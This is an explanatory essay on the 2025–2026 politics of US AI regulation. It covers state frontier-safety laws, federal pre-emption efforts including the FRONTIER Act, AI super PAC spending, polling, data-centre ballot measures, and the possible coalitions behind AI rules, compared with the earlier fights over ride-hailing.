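Two of the state laws matter most for AI safety because they apply to the companies that build the most capable systems, known as frontier models. Governor Newsom signed California's SB 53 in September 2025, a year after vetoing a stricter bill, SB 1047. The law requires large developers to publish how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, and it protects employees who report dangers. Developers must also report serious safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, signed that December, is similar but requires incident reports within 72 hours. Illinois followed in 2026 with SB 315.

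None of these three laws covers jobs, so a company could comply with all of them and still sell software that replaces every call-centre worker in the country.

### What an executive order can and can't do

President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. A president can't cancel a state law by order, because only the Constitution, a statute or an agency rule authorised by Congress can override state law. The order therefore worked indirectly. It directed the attorney general to set up a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court, and it made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband programme. It also asked officials to draft a law overriding state AI laws, except those on child safety, data centres and governments' own use of AI.

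In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission voted 2–0 to seek comment on a policy statement. The statement says that federal regulation overrides a law like Colorado's AI Act where the two conflict. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, responded that the agency has no power to override state law. As of late November, Broadband Breakfast had reported no court ruling on the task force's work or the agency's theory.

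Colorado's 2024 AI act required developers and business users to guard against discrimination by AI systems that make important decisions. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued, and the state replaced the act before a court could rule. The new law, which the governor signed in May 2026, relies mainly on notices to the people affected. The federal lawsuit may have sped up the change, but Colorado had already postponed the act in 2025 after businesses complained, so it might have cut the law back anyway.

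### Compared with the override of city rules

| Step | Ride-hailing | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Rules at the lower level | City bans, driver caps and fingerprint checks | State laws such as SB 53 and the RAISE Act |
| Where companies turned | State legislatures | Congress and the White House |
| Main pressure on legislators | Riders' messages, lobbying and threats to leave | Lobbying and campaign money |
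| What the higher level offered the public | A legal service across the state | At first nothing, and from June 2026 federal safety duties |
| Result | 41 states had limited city powers by 2018 | No federal statute by late November 2026 |

Uber could tell riders that a city rule would take away their service, and it did leave Austin. Californians have not lost a chatbot because of SB 53, so AI companies have had no such loss to warn users about. When Italy's privacy regulator moved against ChatGPT in 2023, OpenAI withdrew the service there, then made changes the regulator wanted and restored it within a month.

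State politicians also have more influence in Congress than city councils had in state capitols, because they help to choose and re-elect its members. That makes it harder for AI companies to take power from them than it was for ride-hailing companies to take power from mayors, whose powers a state can usually remove by ordinary legislation. On 16 June 2026, more than 200 state legislators, including 104 Democrats and 98 Republicans, asked Congress to drop pre-emption from a draft AI bill, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026).

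The number of legislatures matters too. Suppose a company has a one-in-four chance each year of winning the law it wants in any legislature. It should win 12 or 13 states in the first year if it lobbies all 50 state legislatures. If it lobbies Congress instead, it has a 25% chance of winning all 50 states and a 75% chance of winning none. The average is the same, but by lobbying states, the ride-hailing companies could be nearly certain of winning some early laws to copy elsewhere.

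### From a three-year freeze to a federal minimum

In March 2026 the White House proposed a "minimally burdensome national standard". In April, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes a marked shift afterward among Trump officials, who had spent months dismissing warnings about national security.

On 4 June Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published the draft Great American AI Act. The 269-page draft would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes what the draft offered in return: federal rules on safety reporting, independent checks and whistleblower protection.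 Bullock, who works on AI law, called it the best federal safety framework yet proposed, but thought it would do more harm than good because it overrode so many state laws. Industry, civil society and labour groups all objected to parts of it (Washington Examiner, *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*).

Seven weeks later Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, with two more sponsors from each party (Jay Obernolte's office, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). Its duties are stricter than a requirement to publish a plan. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Lori Trahan's office (2026) sets them out:

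- Large developers would publish a safety framework and pay for a yearly independent audit of whether they follow it.
- The very largest, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also hire a federally licensed body to keep assessing whether their precautions are adequate.
- The commerce secretary could suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, with renewal only on fresh evidence.
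- Most violations would cost up to $1 million a day each, and breaking an emergency order up to $10 million.

States could not place new duties on AI developers for transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing, or incident reporting. They would keep their laws protecting minors and their rules on how people and businesses use AI. The summary lists the California, New York and Illinois safety laws as the clause's targets.

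Trahan has since gone further, calling in November for "floor preemption", under which a state law survives if it is more protective than the federal one. For example, if Congress set a seven-day deadline for incident reports, ordinary pre-emption would replace both New York's 72-hour deadline and California's 15-day one, while a floor would replace only California's. It is less clear who would decide whether a state's audit is more protective than a federal one, since audits are harder to rank than deadlines.

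The bill was still in committee in September (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). House committees had approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached a vote of the full House (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

### What $79 million bought in the 2026 elections

Two networks of super PACs paid for most of the fight over AI regulation. Leading the Future, launched in August 2025, wants light regulation and a single set of national rules. Its donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First wants stronger safeguards. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave it $1 million, and in February 2026 Anthropic announced a $20 million gift to a related nonprofit, Public First Action. Anthropic's money can't be spent on elections, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*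 (Sledge, 2026).

Estimates of Leading the Future's funds vary because they count different things. The group said in April that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million (Axios, *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*, 2026). KERA News (2026) put the figure at over $75 million in June and reported that the group had spent $23.5 million, citing a tally of federal filings.

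AI super PACs on all sides spent $79 million across 68 congressional seats (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). A large share went to one Democratic primary in Manhattan, where Alex Bores, a co-author of the RAISE Act, was running for Congress. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. (Sledge gives a slightly lower combined total of $21.3 million.) Bores came second, which the industry could claim as a victory. But the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so the result is weak evidence of whether voters wanted the RAISE Act.

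Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) reports that the technology writer Molly White thought the point was to warn other candidates. If she is right, whether legislators now avoid the subject matters more than who won, but nobody has measured that.

The advertisements often avoided the subject of AI. A Leading the Future affiliate spent about $372,000 on one that praised Chris Gober, a Texas Republican, as a "MAGA warrior" and didn't mention AI directly (The Texas Tribune, 2026). He won his primary. Sledge found that by late October only 5% of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. The most the industry spent on one of these races was $4.8 million for Darline Graham in South Carolina's Senate race. She lost to a Democrat who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline".

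Most Republicans backed by either network lost, but this is weak evidence that the spending was ineffective, because Republicans were losing across the country. Democrats won control of Congress (Chow 2026, *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*) and gained a net 262 state legislative seats. The money spent in safe seats probably bought as little influence as Airbnb's spending did in New York's council elections.

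### Polls and ballots

Most Americans tell pollsters they want AI rules, but the size of the majority varies with the question. In spring 2025 Gallup asked whether the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed AI development, or develop AI as fast as possible even if that meant fewer rules. Eighty percent chose the rules and 9% chose speed. In 2024 the Pew Research Center asked whether people worried more that the government would go too far in regulating AI or not far enough. Fifty-eight percent said not far enough and 21% said too far.

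Neither question covered jobs or whether states or Congress should write the rules. Someone who wants safety rules could favour either side of the pre-emption dispute. The Gallup question also presented slower AI development as the trade-off for safety. Few people feel that trade-off, because it doesn't take away a service they already use, as restrictions on ride-hailing can.

Votes on data centres show more about how strongly people feel. Voters favoured limits in 46 of the 47 local measures they decided in 2026 (McCauley, 2026, *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026*). The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where they rejected a review requirement for certain developments. Forty-one of the measures were on the November ballot, where voters approved five full bans and 12 partial ones. *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026) lists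 nine advisory questions. Seven asked voters to support data centres and two to oppose them, and the opponents won all nine.

The towns weren't a random sample, since people mostly force a vote where a project has already annoyed them. Voters complained mainly about electricity costs and local control (Betz, *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, 2026). A vote to ban a data center is therefore weak evidence of what they think an AI model should be allowed to do.

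### Five possible coalitions

The taxi, hotel and truck cases suggest four things to ask about any group that wants AI rules: whether its losses fall heavily on a few people, what rights or forums it already has, who gives it a public cause, and what it has won.

| Group | Concentrated losses? | Existing right or forum | Public cause | Won so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unions and exposed workers | In some trades, but often spread thinly | Contracts, licensing laws, state legislatures | Patient safety, fair treatment at work | Film contracts, limits on AI therapy and automated dismissals |
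| Creators and publishers | For owners of large catalogues | Copyright and the courts | Consent, protection from copied voices | Settlements and licences |
| Parents and child-safety groups | For a few families, terribly | Lawsuits, state legislatures | Children's safety | Chatbot rules, and exemptions in pre-emption proposals |
| Residents near data centres | Yes | Zoning, local referendums | Power bills, pollution, local control | 46 of 47 ballot measures |
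| Catastrophic-risk groups | No | State legislatures | Preventing mass harm | SB 53, the RAISE Act, Illinois's SB 315 |

**Unions** were natural opponents of the 2025 moratorium because it threatened state laws they had won or were seeking. They have less reason to care about frontier safety laws, since a yearly audit of catastrophic risk would not save call-centre jobs. Whistleblower protection serves both unions and safety researchers, because unions want employees to be able to report dangers without losing their jobs and researchers want to hear those reports. The June draft protected whistleblowers. The July summary of the FRONTIER Act doesn't mention them, but the rest of the larger package may still protect them.

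Creators have sided with AI safety advocates before. In 2024 the actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, urged Newsom to sign SB 1047, but he vetoed it. However, creators most want payment and control over copying, and an AI company can give them both by signing a licence. They then have a financial stake in its success. The alliance would also be awkward because Anthropic, the best-known corporate donor on the side that wants stricter safety rules, agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion over pirated books.

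**Parents** may have the most politically useful cause. Several families have sued chatbot companies over the deaths of teenagers, and in October 2025 California required companion chatbots to follow protocols when users express suicidal thoughts. Both super PAC networks say they support protecting children online, according to an article reproduced by Ted Lieu's office. The December 2025 order and the FRONTIER Act both leave room for state laws protecting minors. Politicians on every side evidently think it unwise to be seen overriding such laws.

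These rules are closer to AI safety than the others because they concern how a model behaves. A company that has to test whether its chatbot encourages self-harm needs some of the same staff and methods as one that tests for other dangers. But a chatbot that harmed one child would fall far short of the FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk, which requires a contribution to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.

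**Residents near data centres** have the best forum for their objections. A town can refuse a building under zoning powers that existed long before AI, and the builder can't ignore a refusal the way Uber ignored a letter. Mahoney (2026) reports in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* that Black environmental organisers had been fighting such projects for years, so the movement could build on their work.

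A local ban on data centres mostly moves construction to another town. If a company has 20 suitable towns to choose from, and each independently has a 90% chance of banning it, the chance that at least one stays open is about 88%. Residents also have less reason to keep campaigning once their own town has won. AI development could slow if whole states adopted bans, or if utilities started to charge data centres enough to matter, but 46 local victories don't automatically lead to either.

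**Catastrophic-risk groups** have won the laws that bear most directly on AI safety, although by Olson's reasoning they should be the weakest. Everyone would benefit from avoiding a disaster, no one stands to lose a licence, and most of the people at risk will never donate.

A few large donors explain part of this, since a rich donor can act as Olson's "group of one". The laws also cost the companies little, because leading developers had already published safety frameworks voluntarily. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before Newsom signed it. Opponents see this support as bootlegging. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic in 2025 of seeking regulatory capture by frightening people. The accusation has some merit, because fixed compliance costs weigh more on smaller rivals. But SB 53's main duties apply only to developers with over $500 million in revenue, and the FRONTIER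 Act puts its heaviest duties on the very largest, so shutting out start-ups was probably not the aim.

### The people who would rather have the AI

AI developers, the businesses that buy their products and the consumers who use them form a sixth force. So far the developers have relied mostly on money rather than on direct lobbying by users, such as the 5,000 emails that riders sent a council overnight. In late 2025, for example, Leading the Future's nonprofit arm announced a $10 million advertising campaign for a national AI law.

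That could change if a rule threatened something people use every day. A law that made chatbots refuse questions about landlords or blood tests, as New York's professional-advice bill might, would let a company send every user in the state the same message Uber used. Frontier safety laws are much harder to campaign against in this way, because users are unlikely to notice a requirement to publish risk assessments.

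Businesses that use AI may matter more than consumers in these coalitions. They already have lobbyists in every state capitol and can argue that a rule will raise their costs, as hospitals did when they opposed the California nurses' bills. But their interests can differ from those of AI developers. A bank that uses AI would be happy for the developer to pay for safety tests and take the blame when something goes wrong. Rules like SB 53 put the duties on the developer, so most businesses have little reason to oppose them. Colorado's 2024 act, which also regulated businesses that use AI, did not last.

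### Where taxis and hotels are a poor guide

Uber damaged one industry, taxis, which had its own regulators, its own rules and, in some cities, tradable medallions. AI affects law, nursing, illustration and trucking at once, and these fields have different regulators and workers who want different things. A threat this broad could produce a broad coalition, but it could as easily produce many small campaigns that each stop when they get their own exemption.

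Few taxi medallion owners had a use for Uber in 2012, and hotels gained nothing from Airbnb rentals. Hospitals, film studios and law firms, however, can buy AI and keep the savings. These firms have the money and the lobbyists, and they may oppose their own workers over AI rules, as the large trucking companies did over driverless trucks.

The most serious problem is that coalition partners may want rules for different purposes. Taxi owners who won a limit on cars got more or less what they wanted. But a rule that only a human may be called a nurse does nothing for someone who worries that an AI system might escape its developer's control. Protective rules could even make matters worse if legislators pass them and move on, believing they have dealt with AI.

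### Could such alliances still bring safety rules sooner?

These coalitions have arguably already formed. The federal moratorium on state AI laws failed partly because Senator Blackburn cared about singers and children, and a coalition of unions, state officials and advocacy groups gave other senators reasons to oppose it too. Safety groups could not have stopped it without people who had never thought about catastrophic risk. If it had passed, California would have had much less reason to enact SB 53 three months later.

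The same breadth seems to have improved the federal bill. An advocacy coalition wrote to Trahan in May urging her to reject any deal that overrode state AI laws (Tech Oversight, 2026), and the state legislators' letter followed in June. By late July, the general freeze on state AI laws had been narrowed to three subjects. In a statement published by Capitol Releases, the advocate Nat Purser credited "substantial engagement and feedback" for the change. Advocates have an interest in crediting their own work, but the order of events is consistent with Purser's explanation.

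The narrowing also shows how the alliance could split. The FRONTIER Act overrides state laws only on catastrophic risk and spares those on children, the use of AI and government purchasing. Parents, unions and therapists could accept this and lose almost nothing. MacKenzie, in *Reps. Trahan, Obernolte Propose Bill to Preempt State AI Laws*, attacked the June draft for endangering laws that protect artists and children. His organisation, Americans for Responsible Innovation, could not make that case nearly as well against the July bill.

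Opposing a bill can also delay the rules that safety groups want. State laws mostly require companies to publish and report, while the FRONTIER Act would add licensed assessors and a power to suspend a dangerous model. Holding out for a federal minimum that states can exceed is the right choice if the federal duties turn out to be weak in practice, but a mistake if the suspension power matters more than the states' freedom to go further. Nobody can settle this from the bill's text, because it depends on how strict the minimum standards are, and the Commerce Department would write those after the law passed.

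Trahan's floor would resolve most of the conflict for safety groups but remove the industry's main reason to accept the bill. Leading the Future wants one national rulebook, and under a floor companies would face federal rules plus any stricter ones that California, New York and Illinois kept. Democrats will control Congress from January 2027, but the president, who ordered lawsuits against state AI laws, will still hold the veto.
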